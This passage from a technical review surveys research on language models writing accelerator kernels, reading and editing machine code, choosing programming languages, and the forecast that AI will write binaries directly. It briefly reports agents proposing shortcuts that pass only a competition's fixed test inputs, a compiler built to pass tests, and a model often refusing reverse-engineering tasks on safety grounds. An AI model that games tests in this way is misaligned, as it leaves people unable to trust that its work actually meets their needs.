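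On Amazon's Trainium accelerator, feedback made an even larger difference. *NKI-Agent* (Tang, Huan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 solved 6% of 150 tasks in one attempt and 77.3% with a compiler, a test tool and up to ten turns. In one example, the agent's first version used `nl.matmul`, and the compiler returned an error stating that this function does not exist and giving the correct one, `nisa.nc_matmul`. The second version had blocks of the wrong shape, the third compiled but gave wrong numbers, and the fourth passed.

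The tools may not explain the whole difference. Tang and colleagues attribute most of the gains on hard tasks to a prompt with kernel templates. A small Qwen model also solved 14% in one attempt, more than Opus, so something besides knowledge of the language may have lowered Opus's score.

Correct kernels are often slower than the chip makers' own, even on familiar hardware. In *KernelGenBench*, Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had models write kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for GPUs. On an NVIDIA A100, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote correct replacements for 94% of 50 routines from NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, but the replacements averaged about half of cuBLAS's speed. On an ARM chip with SVE, the best agents that Huang and colleagues tested were 2.74 times as fast as ncnn, a general library for neural networks, but only 0.70 times as fast as ARM's hand-tuned KleidiAI. A large speedup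 therefore often means the code used for comparison was poorly tuned.

### Documentation, examples, tools or hardware

A new accelerator usually has less documentation than an NVIDIA GPU, fewer public programs and less mature tools, and it may also be harder to program. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026), which describes an agent for repairing Ascend C kernels, attributes the near-zero success of single attempts to a combination of unfamiliar functions, strict hardware constraints and scarce training data. Separating such causes requires experiments that change one at a time.

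The obvious way to test how much documentation and examples help is to run the same model on the same kernels with neither, with the manual only, with examples only, and with both. *Evolution of Kernels* (Chen, Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports almost exactly this experiment on a RISC-V chip, with Qwen3-235B trying to speed up 66 kernels from ncnn.

| Material the model could look up | Kernels improved | Average speedup |
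|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1.24 |
| Code examples | 60 | 1.28 |
| RISC-V and chip manuals | 62 | 1.39 |
| Both | 66 | 1.47 |

The manuals helped more than the examples. But the examples came from the history of OpenBLAS, and many were for other processors, so good RISC-V examples might have helped more. In every condition, the model also began with a working kernel and a list of optimisation ideas. The experiment therefore shows what helps a model improve a kernel, and writing one from scratch may require different help.

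As a control, Huang and colleagues also gave ARM's manual to an agent running GPT-5.6-luna, one of the weaker models in their study, and got a different result. The manual didn't help on SVE, where the agent's kernels went from 1.07 times the reference speed to 1.00. On SME2, the latest version of the matrix extension, they went from 8% of the expert speed to 13%, but not because the agent had learned SME2. With the manual, 14 of its 20 best kernels used Neon, ARM's older vector extension, compared with seven without it. The agent may already have known most of what the SVE manual covers, and on SME2 it needed a different way of organising the calculation.

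A third study, *JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026), mixes the two kinds of help. It raised the share of correct programs for Google's TPU accelerators from 5.8% to 37.3% with "curated documentation", which included code examples and a list of rules as well as descriptions of the hardware and its functions. *MaxKernel* (2026), another TPU system, separates the two by letting its agents search the documentation but not hand-tuned kernels.

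The effect of the tools is easier to isolate when the language stays the same. Zang and colleagues ran 110 of their Triton tasks on NVIDIA hardware and five less common platforms, including chips from the Chinese companies Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX. In single attempts, Opus 4.6 solved 39% on NVIDIA and between 37% and 46% on the others. With Claude Code, it solved 92% on NVIDIA and between 83% and 96% on the others. Although the prompts mentioned each platform's constraints, these results suggest an unfamiliar chip is much less of an obstacle when the language is familiar.

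Claude Code still used between 1.27 and 2.06 times as many tokens on the less common platforms as on NVIDIA, and on one of them its kernels ran at only 18% of the speed of the built-in ones. AutoKernel, a specialised agent running GLM-5.0, fell from 87% correct on NVIDIA to 25% on Iluvatar. Some of the failures in the logs came from the platforms' software. Moore Threads' compiler repeatedly rejected code that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit integers, and Iluvatar's sometimes hung or crashed. A simple way to check whether the software is at fault would be to compile kernels that experts know to be correct and see if those fail too.

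None of these studies isolates the effect of the hardware's difficulty. A future study could do this by simulating a well-known processor with all its instructions renamed and its manual rewritten to match. The disguised processor would be as unfamiliar to models as a new one, but no harder to program than the original. If models did well on it and badly on Sunway, with equally good manuals and equally reliable tools, Sunway's design would be the likely cause of the difference.

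The SME2 results suggest that better models can overcome some of this difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 used the matrix tiles in 15 of its 18 final kernels, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro used them in only one of its 18. On one matrix multiplication, Opus reached 94% of the expert speed and DeepSeek reached 5%.

### Agents that write their own manual

If the documentation is poor, agents can fill the gaps by running experiments on the chip. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) describes how agents worked for 12 days in September 2026 on an entry for a competition to speed up three kernels on a FuriosaAI accelerator. The chip's programming language is new and has little documentation. Up to 36 agents worked at once, running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

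Before they optimised anything, the agents summarised the language's manual and checked all 716 of the summary's citations against it. They also wrote small test programs to measure the chip. One showed that the chip's two halves together loaded data only 1.47 times as fast as one half alone, so the halves must share some limited resource. Finally, the agents turned compiler errors into 141 rules about what the language allows.

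The final kernels were on average 9.3 times as fast as the official starting versions and placed seventh among 79 teams. The starting versions were slow, so comparing the final kernels with the chip's limit is more informative. Each took at most 1.25 times as long as Chun estimates the chip needs just to load the kernel's data. It's unclear from a single run how much the agents' notes contributed. The agents also proposed shortcuts that worked only on the competition's fixed test inputs. Chun at first accepted these shortcuts but later banned them.

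## Reading and editing machine code directly

In all the kernel studies, a compiler or assembler translated the model's code into machine code. A model that edits machine code directly has to do that work itself, and much of it is keeping track of where each byte is in the file.

### One inserted instruction

The x86-64 version of the array function `total` comes to 19 bytes, shown here as pairs of hexadecimal digits.

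| Position | Bytes | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `31 C0` | `xor eax, eax` |
| 2 | `31 C9` | `xor ecx, ecx` |
| 4 | `48 39 F1` | `cmp rcx, rsi` (label `next`) |
| 7 | `7D 09` | `jge done` |
| 9 | `48 03 04 CF` | `add rax, [rdi + rcx*8]` |
| 13 | `48 FF C1` | `inc rcx` |
| 16 | `EB F2` | `jmp next` |
| 18 | `C3` | `ret` (label `done`) |

A jump instruction contains the distance from its own end to its target. `jge done` ends at position 9 and its target is at 18, so its second byte is `09`. `jmp next` ends at 18 and goes back to 4, a distance of −14. In one byte, −14 is written as 256 − 14 = 242, or `F2` in hexadecimal.

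To make the function add 1 to every element, we can insert `inc rax` (`48 FF C0`) after the `add`. The code after it moves forward three bytes, so `jge` now has to skip 12 bytes (`0C`) and `jmp` has to go back 17 (`EF`).

If we forget to change the two jumps, the program still runs. Given an array of 1, 2 and 3, it adds the first element and the extra 1, then moves on to the second element. Then `jmp` goes back 14 bytes and lands on `jge`, skipping the comparison. `jge` therefore acts on the result of `inc rcx`, which is positive, and jumps to position 18, which now holds the last byte of `inc rcx`. From there, the processor reads `C1 EB F2`, a valid instruction that shifts the number in `ebx` 18 bits to the right, and then `C3`, which returns. The function returns 2 instead of 9 and also overwrites `rbx`, which it was supposed to preserve.

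On x86-64, an outdated jump can land in the middle of an instruction because instructions vary in length, up to 15 bytes, and the same bytes form different instructions depending on where the processor starts reading. According to Wikipedia's *Machine code*, Microsoft's Altair BASIC overlapped instructions on purpose to save memory. On 64-bit ARM, every instruction is four bytes long and a jump counts its distance in whole instructions, so an outdated jump would land on the wrong instruction but never in the middle of one.

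Editing a larger program means keeping more values consistent. A jump with a one-byte distance reaches at most 127 bytes forward. A `jge` that has to reach further takes up six bytes instead of two, and the extra bytes can push other jumps out of range. Function calls and references to data also contain distances, and the headers of a Windows or Linux program file record where its parts begin and how large they are.

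### Tokens per byte

Models usually receive machine code as a hexadecimal dump, which lists the bytes as rows of text. The technology site ilsoftware.it estimates that 10 MB of code in this form takes about 24 million tokens, or 2.4 tokens per byte. At that rate, a model that can take in a million tokens has room for only about 400 KB of machine code.

Translating the bytes into a more readable form helps, but the result can still be too long for a model to read at once. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) examined 4,000 real programs that had been decompiled, or turned from machine code back into C-like text. Depending on the group of programs, between 1.9% and 39.1% were still too long for a million-token context window. Assembly needed about twice as much room as the decompiled text.

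Another approach is to add tokens for raw bytes to a language model's vocabulary, as *Large Byte Model* does to answer questions about malware. Ordinary language models can now process the raw bytes of small programs and answer questions about them, although the paper's abstract says they can't.

### Three programs edited as hexadecimal text

In 1986, Mark Russinovich of Microsoft published a short program for the Apple II's 6502 processor in a magazine, as hexadecimal numbers without source code. According to FOSS Force's *AI is Open Source's Big Moment. Is it Ready?* (2026), an AI model reconstructed the logic from the numbers, added labels and comments, and found a bug in which a routine fails to check whether a search succeeded. This early test was fairly easy, because 6502 instructions are only one to three bytes long and the magazine article may have been in the model's training data.

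George Xenos and Sotiris Giannopoulos went further in *Programming in the Machine Code Space* (2026), which ilsoftware.it covers. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol hexadecimal dumps of programs of up to 70 KB, or about 170,000 tokens at 2.4 tokens per byte. The model couldn't run commands, open files or check its conclusions, and it had only one attempt.

One of the programs was `ministat`, a small statistics tool from the FreeBSD operating system. GPT-6.1 Sol worked out the tool's options and found an anomaly, which now has a FreeBSD bug report. The model also recognised a 4,608-byte piece of Windows malware as a loader that fetches code from elsewhere and runs it. The open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached a similar conclusion but misidentified more of the Windows functions the malware calls.

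The researchers then asked for new features in a word counter, an encryption tool and a simple accounting ledger. The files were not allowed to grow, so the new instructions had to fit into unused space or replace existing ones. All three edited programs passed the researchers' tests.

This is a remarkable result for a single attempt without tools, since one wrong distance can ruin a program. But three successes are too few to establish a success rate, and ilsoftware.it doesn't mention any failed edits, so it's unclear whether the researchers tried others. The tests were also the researchers' own. The source code of `ministat` is public, so the model may have recognised the program and recalled what it does. The malware and the edits are better evidence, though compilers produce many of the same patterns in every program, and a model could have learned these from disassembled code.

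The 70 KB limit rules out most commercial software. Finder, the Mac file manager, is a 25.8 MB executable that would take about 62 million tokens.

### Larger programs, with a decompiler

The best evidence on programs that the model can't have seen before comes from SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering benchmark. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs for the benchmark in C, C++, Rust and Go. The programs include games, malware and the software of a fictional microcontroller, and average 16,900 lines of source code. The researchers compiled them in various ways into 262 binaries (compiled program files), many with extra protection against analysis.

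Each binary comes with six tasks. For a program that compresses files into an unknown format, for instance, the agent must write a decoder that restores six archives exactly. A binary counts as solved only if the agent completes all six tasks.

OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the figures in the first two rows of the table. The runs behind those figures had no safety restrictions and no cost limit. The last row comes from runs that Spence and colleagues limited to 500 steps and six hours, using the public versions of the models.

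| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions, one attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| No restrictions, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Public version, one attempt | 82.3% | 31.5% |

The public scores exclude runs that produced no gradable result. Astra often refused the work on safety grounds, and only 181 of its 262 runs counted. Of all 262 binaries, Astra solved 57% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 31%.

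OpenAI's announcement also lists 12.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the same row as the 88.0%. The 12.5% matches Opus 5's score under the public limits, so the two scores aren't comparable. Without restrictions, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reached 82.1%.

The agents in SRE-Bench had tools including the decompiler Ghidra, the disassembler radare2, the debugger GDB and the program-analysis tool angr. They could therefore turn most of the machine code into assembly or C-like text instead of reading raw bytes, and they could run parts of the program and watch what happened. The benchmark measures how well a model can understand a compiled program with a professional's tools, whereas Xenos and Giannopoulos tested whether a model could understand one without them.

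The weaker models seem to depend on the names of functions and variables much more than on the instructions themselves. When these names were removed by stripping the binary, the four weakest models lost 50–71% of their score, GPT-5.6 Sol and two Claude models lost 10–15%, and Astra lost nothing. Compiler optimisation, which makes code harder for people to follow, had little effect on the four strongest models.

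Spence and colleagues also checked whether familiarity helps, using three compression programs without extra protection. The first was private and had only 1,100 lines. The second was the well-known program gzip with about 200 lines changed, and the third was private and full-sized. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all eight builds of the first two for at most $2.78 each. On the third, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven builds and GPT-5.5 only three, at more than ten times the cost of the small private program. A model can apparently work through a large program quickly if it recognises it, which is a reason for caution about `ministat`.

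How well models read machine code also depends on what they are asked. In *Humans vs. Machines*, three of nine agents scored within one point of the best human on two compact programs. HackerNoon's *Claude Can Code. Can It Detect Backdoors in Binaries?* describes a test in which the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found hidden backdoors 49% of the time. Most models also raised many false alarms about clean programs. Finding a backdoor requires judging what a program is not supposed to do, which is a different skill from working out what it does.

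### Source code that compiles but behaves differently

Another way to test understanding is to have a model write source code that does the same thing as a binary. Researchers usually check whether this code compiles and passes a few tests. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) shows that these checks aren't enough to establish that the code does the same thing as the binary.

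One example is a function that converts a position in a stream of pixels into x and y coordinates. The image is divided into bands six columns wide, but the last band can have a different width. The model SK2Decompile recovered the function with one variable for both widths. The function's ten tests never reach the last band, so the recovered version passed them all. For position 100 in an image 16 columns wide and 8 rows high, the last band is four columns wide. The original function returns (12, 6), while the recovered version returns (8, −2), a row outside the image.

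Liu and colleagues looked for such cases with a fuzzer, a program that generates inputs to reach as much of the original code as possible, and compared the two versions' results. Of 12,133 recovered functions that had passed every supplied test, 4.9% behaved differently on at least one of the new inputs. They then took 291 functions from GitHub libraries. In the table, "same behaviour" means the code compiled and matched the original on every generated input.

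| Method | Compiled | Same behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75% | 74% |
| LLM4Decompile, rewriting Ghidra's output | 90% | 62% |
| Hex-Rays, a commercial decompiler | 81% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2, rewriting Hex-Rays' output | 80% | 71% |
| GLM-5.2, from assembly | 41% | 28% |

LLM4Decompile made more functions compile but fewer behave correctly. When Ghidra can't determine a type, it writes a placeholder such as `undefined4`, which often stops the code from compiling but shows an analyst where the gap is. A language model tends to fill the gap with a plausible guess. Across the systems, compiled code that contained an invented type, data field or function call behaved differently from the original 53% of the time, compared with 20% for code without one. Models may guess more on harder functions, so the guesses may not account for the whole difference.

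Wrong guesses can also hide security holes. Liu and colleagues tested 287 functions with known vulnerabilities. In 25 of LLM4Decompile's versions, the input that crashes the original no longer caused a crash. An analyst who tested only the recovered code could conclude that the program was safe.

GLM-5.2's two scores are the most direct evidence here of how much the code's representation matters. The model preserved the behaviour of 71% of the functions when it started from a decompiler's C-like text, but only 28% when it started from assembly. The first task was also easier because the decompiler had already produced correct code for most of the functions, which the model only had to avoid breaking.

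Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *SoK*, a survey with tests on 45,000 samples, that decompiled text makes methods easier to transfer between processors. The methods they tested did worse on Thumb-2, a compact ARM instruction set for small devices, than on standard instruction sets. Recovery was also much less successful for languages other than C. But on SRE-Bench, Astra scored highest on programs written in Go and lowest on those written in C. The recovery studies mostly used small or specialised models, so their failures may be weak evidence about the strongest agents.

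*AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Intezer used one such agent, Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, to recover about 3,100 lines of source code for an entire backdoor called TinyTurla-NG. After the code was compiled, a comparison tool matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions and rated the two files 92.8% similar. The researchers stress that these figures describe the program's structure, and they checked its behaviour separately, function by function. Their reconstruction of Finder still had gaps, for example in how it handles files stored online.

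### Has reading improved faster than writing?

Language models have clearly become better at reading machine code. On the same binaries, the share solved in one attempt was 32 percentage points higher for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reasoning effort also matters a great deal, as Sol solved only 5.8% at its medium setting. Astra solved 72.2% at medium, using about a seventh as many output tokens as Sol used at its maximum setting.

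None of these studies gave successive models the same task of writing machine code, so there is no similar pair of scores for writing. The three edits by GPT-6.1 Sol show only what one model could do. Claude's progress from barely working compilers to one that can build Linux suggests that models have also become much better at producing machine code indirectly, by writing a program that generates it.

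Astra's 88% and the low scores for writing assembly therefore don't show that models read machine code better than they write assembly. The agents on SRE-Bench were newer and had a decompiler, a debugger and hours to work, while many of the models that wrote assembly had one attempt and no tools. Reading may still be easier, because a model that misreads one instruction can often work out a function's purpose from the rest, whereas a single wrong byte was enough to break `total`.

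A fair comparison would test several generations of models, without tools, on new, private programs. Each model would do two tasks: predict a program's output for given inputs from its bytes, and write a program's bytes from a description. Because the tasks may not be equally hard, the researchers should find the longest program each model gets right half the time on each task, then compare how that length grows from one generation to the next. The writing task would also provide more useful evidence on the forecast that AI will produce binaries directly.

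## Which language models choose when the choice is theirs

In nearly all the experiments so far, the researchers decided which language the model had to write. Ordinary users often don't name a language when they ask a chatbot for something like a program to sort their photos, so the model has to pick one. Here, "prefers a language" means that the model uses that language most often when the prompt allows any, whatever the reason.

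### Python in 23 cases out of 40

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small open model Mistral-7B. They took tasks from six collections of coding problems, removed every task that mentioned a language, and asked each model for three solutions. Python appeared in the answers to 90–97% of the tasks, depending on the model. Java came second for every model, at 2–10%.

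In one collection, AixBench, both Claude models used Java more often than Python. AixBench's reference solutions are in Java, so the descriptions may have hinted at Java without naming it.

Python suits short exercises, so the researchers also tested the eight models on five projects for which they consider it a poor choice, because it runs slowly and handles parallel work inefficiently. They asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for each project. The table shows which language the models used most.

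| Project | Models that mostly used Python | Main language of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent web server | 2 | JavaScript (5), Go (1) |
| Cross-platform graphical interface | 4 | JavaScript (3), Dart (1) |
| Low-latency trading platform | 7 | Java (1) |
| Parallel task-processing library | 7 | C++ (1) |
| System-level application | 3 | C (3), C++ (2) |

Python led in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%) and JavaScript in eight. None of the 4,000 responses used Rust, although its speed and memory safety suit several of these projects.

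The choice did depend on the project, since five of the eight models mostly wrote the system-level application in C or C++. But seven mostly used Python for the trading platform, where speed is the main requirement. The 58% comes from only five project descriptions, and another five could have given a very different figure. The researchers also didn't measure how well the programs ran, and a Python prototype may be a reasonable answer to a request for "initial code".

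Python's lead is smaller in everyday use. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined real ChatGPT conversations in which the user's first message named no language. Python made up just over a third of the code, followed by Bash, C++, HTML and JavaScript. Unlike most benchmark tasks, real requests often imply a language (a web page needs HTML, for instance).

### Recommending one language and writing another

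Twist and colleagues also asked the models to list the best languages for each project in order. They compared this ranking with how often the model had used each language, using Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of languages and checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs agree and $D$ pairs disagree, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose a model recommends C++, Rust, Java and Python, in that order, but writes 80 programs in Python, 15 in C++, five in Java and none in Rust. The rankings agree on two of the six pairs (C++ before Rust and C++ before Java) and disagree on the other four, so $\tau$ is −0.33. The researchers used a version of the formula that corrects for ties.

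No model showed a statistically significant correlation between the languages it recommended and those it used on any of the five projects. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it sounds, because in about half of the combinations of model and project, the model used only one language and all the others tied at zero. With that many ties, the correlation would not have been significant even if the model had also recommended that language first.

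The language a model recommended first was the one it used most in only seven of the 40 combinations. The models rarely ranked Python highly for these projects, and some left it out. They had evidently learned the usual advice about which languages suit such work, but the advice had little influence on the code they wrote.

### Agents and the rise of TypeScript

These eight models date from 2024 or earlier. GitHub's annual report on activity on its site, *Octoverse* (2026), has newer data. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese summary of the report, agents that aren't told which language to use choose from a fairly narrow range, most often TypeScript. TypeScript is JavaScript with added types, which a compiler can check before the program runs.

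GitHub also compared repositories that show signs of agent use with those that don't. The table shows the share of each group that has TypeScript as its main language.

| Repository created | Signs of agents | No signs of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 27% | 17% |
| In 2026 | 35% | 24% |

TypeScript is more common in repositories where agents are used, but its share rose almost as much in the others, by seven percentage points compared with eight. Agents' choices therefore can't explain the whole rise, unless many of the other repositories also used agents without leaving a trace. Another cause, according to GitHub's *Octoverse* for 2025, is that nearly every major framework for web interfaces now sets up new projects in TypeScript.

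*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) covers more languages. It compares about 6,900 projects created after August 2025 with about 14,900 older ones, all of which use agents. A project can count towards several languages.

| Language | Older projects | Newer projects |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 21.4% | 30.7% |
| Python | 14.1% | 20.3% |
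| Rust | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| Go | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| C++ | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Java | 3.1% | 0.7% |

Rust's share doubled and Java's fell by more than three quarters. Robbes and colleagues think Rust suits agents because its compiler does extensive checks and gives detailed feedback, but they didn't test this. People also made many of these choices, and many of the newer projects are themselves tools for AI agents. The sample includes only projects with at least ten stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, so it excludes the short scripts for which a model may be most likely to use Python.

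Python's share also grew, despite the move towards typed languages. The order is different when developers report which languages they use. @IT's *2026年「よく使うプログラミング言語」ランキングTOP 10* compares three large surveys from the autumn of 2026. TypeScript came first on GitHub, but Python came first in a survey by the software company JetBrains, with 65% of developers using it, and JavaScript came first in a survey by the programming site Stack Overflow.

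None of these sources repeats the 2025 experiment with current models, so they can't show how much the models themselves have changed. The new figures come mostly from whole applications, while the old ones came from short exercises and first drafts. TypeScript may now be the usual choice for applications, and Python still the usual choice for small jobs. For example, the agents that solved Brainfuck problems wrote their generators in Python.

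An agent's default also matters much less once a project contains code. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested this with six small decisions, such as whether to number records with integers. Four agents, built on models from two companies, made the same default choice in 359 of 360 runs when the project had no example to follow. When all the existing code did the opposite, they followed it in 359 of 360 runs. The experiment didn't cover the choice of language, but an agent would presumably have even more reason to continue a Java project in Java.

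### Frequency, reward or judgement

A preference for Python could come from the training text, if requests there that name no language are usually followed by Python code. It could also come from post-training, if Python answers earned higher rewards. Or the model could choose Python because that language works best for the task.

The models' choice of libraries supports the first explanation. Twist and colleagues gave the models 525 Python tasks that didn't name a library. The models used pandas, a data library from 2010, in 58% of them, and never used Polars, a library from 2020 that does similar work and was gaining GitHub stars twice as fast. Older libraries appear in far more public code.

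Public code contains about as much Java as Python, but the models used Python many times as often as Java. Twist and colleagues infer that companies either put extra Python in their training data or encourage its use in post-training. The sampling settings don't explain the difference, at least for the four commercial models. These ran at a temperature of 1.0, so each token was drawn at random according to the model's own probabilities, and a small lead for Python would have stayed small.

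The inference is still uncertain, because gigabytes of code are the wrong measure. A model that answers a question in plain English will draw more on tutorials and forum answers than on the source code of large business systems, and Python's share of tutorials may be much higher than its share of the code on GitHub.

Post-training could produce a strong preference for Python if the program that scores the answers can run only Python, as with the original LiveCodeBench, because a correct answer in any other language then gets no reward. Companies don't publish their rewards, so outsiders can't check how common this is. But outsiders could give the same open-ended requests to an open model before and after its post-training. A preference already present in the base model must come from pre-training, and any change afterwards must come from post-training. None of these studies made that comparison.

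If models chose languages by judgement, their choice should change with the task, and the chosen language should work better than the alternatives. The choice does change somewhat. Python is also a good choice for most models on short contest problems, where Wu and colleagues found that they typically use fewer tokens in it than in Java, Rust or OCaml. But a model that had trained most on Python would make the same choice and be just as successful, so this doesn't show whether judgement or training is the cause. The gap between the languages models recommend and the ones they use is better evidence, and it counts against judgement, at least in the 2024 models.

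### Do types help agents?

People who consider TypeScript a sound choice usually argue that type checks catch a model's mistakes early. In 平田 (2026), *GitHubで人気の言語ランキング「PythonがTypeScriptに抜かれた」ことの意味*, Anders Hejlsberg, TypeScript's lead designer, argues that types let both people and AI verify code reliably. Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, thinks the problem lies more in the training data than in Python itself. Python has optional types, but few tutorials teach them, so training data contains little Python code that uses them.

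Nazarova (2026), in *Type errors cost our coding agents under 1% of their time*, tested whether types help agents finish more tasks. In public benchmarks of real bugs and feature requests, agents solved about 65% of equally difficult tasks in both typed and dynamic languages, and 67% in Python. TypeScript did no better than plain JavaScript in any of three benchmarks. Agents ran the type checker in only one of ten TypeScript runs.

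Nazarova also ran agents 104 times on one web application in Ruby, a dynamic language, with and without added type tools. The agents solved 58% of the tasks in plain Ruby and 57–61% with the tools, which took up 20–28% of their time. Nazarova heads Evil Martians, a consultancy that works with Ruby and so has an interest in this result, but the runs and scripts are public.

These results suggest that agents don't need types to fix code in an established project. They are weaker evidence about new projects, and they don't show whether types make an agent's work easier for a person to check. GitHub thinks people who use agents choose TypeScript because types make this checking easier, which could be a sound reason even if the agents solve no more tasks.

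Other comparisons of languages are harder to interpret. *LoLBench* (2026) gave 28 agents large changes to make in big software systems. On average, their code passed 48.5% of the new tests in C and C++, 46.3% in Rust, 31.7% in Python, 21.7% in TypeScript and 6.0% in Java. But each language had its own projects, so the Java tasks may have been harder.

In another experiment, which Nazarova cites, the Ruby developer Yusuke Endoh had Claude Code build a small version of the Git program 600 times, in 15 language setups. The statically typed languages took 1.4 to 2.6 times as much time and money. Luu, in *What's the best programming language for coding agents?*, describes a mistake in the scoring. One test called a program at a location that didn't exist until an agent working in Go linked it to its own program. After that, the test ran the Go program whichever language it was supposed to be scoring.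 Rust was recorded as failing only because it was tested before the link existed.

The causes also become harder to separate over time, because code written in the languages chosen now becomes training data for later models. InfoQ's *GitHub Data Shows AI Tools Creating "Convenience Loops"* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers pick a language that AI tools handle well, their code adds to the training data for that language, and the next tools handle it better still. Agents now contribute much of that code themselves. By September 2026, they had started more than 40% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub, up from 17% in March. A few years later, a preference that began with a reward or a framework's default settings could therefore look like the effect of plentiful training data.

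## The forecast that AI will write binaries instead of source code

The languages that agents choose were all made for people, and all need a compiler or interpreter. At a staff meeting of his AI company, xAI, in February 2026, Elon Musk forecast that AI will soon do without these languages. Reuters' *Musk reorganizes xAI after SpaceX merger and ahead of blockbuster IPO* (2026) quotes him as saying that "maybe even by the end of this year" people won't bother with coding, because "the AI just creates the binary directly". NDTV's *Why Elon Musk Says This Once Top Job May Be Dead* reports that he also said AI can make a much more efficient binary than any compiler can, and that coding is an intermediate step that will probably be unnecessary by the end of the year.

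AI will write binaries instead of source code only if models can write whole programs as machine code and people have a reason to prefer those programs to compiled ones. Models could gain the ability long before anyone has a good reason to use it.

### What a compiler isn't allowed to change

A compiler has to preserve what the source code specifies, even where the programmer only needed something simpler. Suppose a C program sorts a million prices and then prints the highest. Sorting takes roughly 20 million comparisons, while finding the highest price takes one million. A compiler will normally keep the sort because it has no rule for identifying the programmer's purpose. A model given that purpose can leave the sort out. One of the models that Wei and colleagues tested made a similar simplification when it replaced a counting loop with a single instruction.

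But a model could just as well remove the sort from the C code and compile it. Writing the binary directly has an advantage only for improvements that source code can't express. For example, a model could reserve a register for one value throughout a program and ignore the usual calling convention inside it. Compilers do some of this too, and the savings matter mainly in short routines that run very often, some of which programmers already write in assembly.

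Supporters of the forecast can also point to training by reward, which doesn't need examples of machine code written by people. But this training has nothing to reinforce if every early attempt fails. The model that Wei and colleagues trained could begin by returning GCC's assembly unchanged, and it never learned to write working assembly from C alone. Developers might avoid this problem by starting with very short programs and gradually making them longer.

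### Shavit's argument from chess and Go

The third argument is that source code is made readable for people, who may stop reading it. Nir Shavit, a computer scientist at MIT, makes this case in *Farewell to human readable code* (MIT CSAIL, 2026). Programs for chess and Go at first imitated human play, but once they trained by playing against themselves, they began to make moves that even grandmasters find hard to explain. Models now write tidy functions with sensible names because they learned from people's code. Shavit expects that when training rewards them for performance instead, they will similarly find shortcuts that work well but are very hard to read.

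Programs will then become what Shavit calls "algorithmic objects", which people will be able to test but will learn little from inspecting. People will rely on other AI tools to check that the programs are correct and safe. Shavit doesn't think maintenance will suffer, because the AI that wrote a program can always be used to analyse or change it.

The comparison with games is imperfect because the rules of chess define a win completely, while tests define only part of what people want from software. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, reviewed the C compiler written by Anthropic's agents. In *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), he concludes that several of its design choices were aimed at passing the tests and that it won't work well far beyond them. Training that rewards only test results and speed could produce the unreadable code that Shavit predicts, but also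 faults that nobody can see.

Bringing back the model that wrote a program may not help much either. The agents that Nicholas Carlini ran to build this compiler started each session with no memory of earlier ones. Carlini therefore told them to keep detailed notes on the project and its progress, and gave one agent the job of merging duplicated code. A model that has to relearn a program each session benefits from clear names and comments, though models with better memory might need them less.

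Even if Shavit is right, it doesn't follow that models will write binaries. A program that people can't understand can still be written in Rust, and a compiler can then translate it for any common processor.

### What a language offers besides readability

Mark Seemann, a programmer who wrote a book about readable code, argues in *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (blog.ploeh.dk) that programming languages would still be useful in a future where nobody reads code.

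One problem with having AI write binaries is portability, because machine code for an x86-64 processor won't run on an ARM chip. A model could write a separate binary for each, but Seemann points out that models don't give the same answer every time, so the versions might behave differently. Each would need its own full set of tests. With source code, the model writes the program once and compilers translate it for each processor.

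A central objection in engrlog's *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* (2026) is that a language model is less predictable than a compiler, which always produces the same binary from the same source code and settings. This matters most when a program changes, since a model has to write the binary for a finished program only once and users can copy it. After a one-line edit, a compiler preserves the meaning of all the other lines, but a model that writes a new binary may also alter unrelated parts of the program. The model could edit the old binary instead, as GPT-6.1 Sol did with three small programs, but it would then have to keep every jump and address consistent itself.

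Seemann's other main reason is that source code is easier to check. A strict type system rejects many faulty programs before they run, and some languages rule out whole classes of error, such as writing past the end of an array. A processor, by contrast, will try to execute almost any bytes. Seemann also thinks that tests can't show that a program is secure, because an attacker will look for inputs that nobody tested.

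The evidence on types is mixed. Nazarova found that agents finished about as many tasks in dynamic languages as in typed ones, so type checks may do little to help models complete them. But the work was judged by running tests, so those benchmarks provide little evidence about security.

### The cost in tokens

Glauber Costa, the founder of the database company Turso, objects to the forecast because of cost. engrlog quotes him as saying that compiling is a solved problem and uses only processor time, which is cheaper than tokens.

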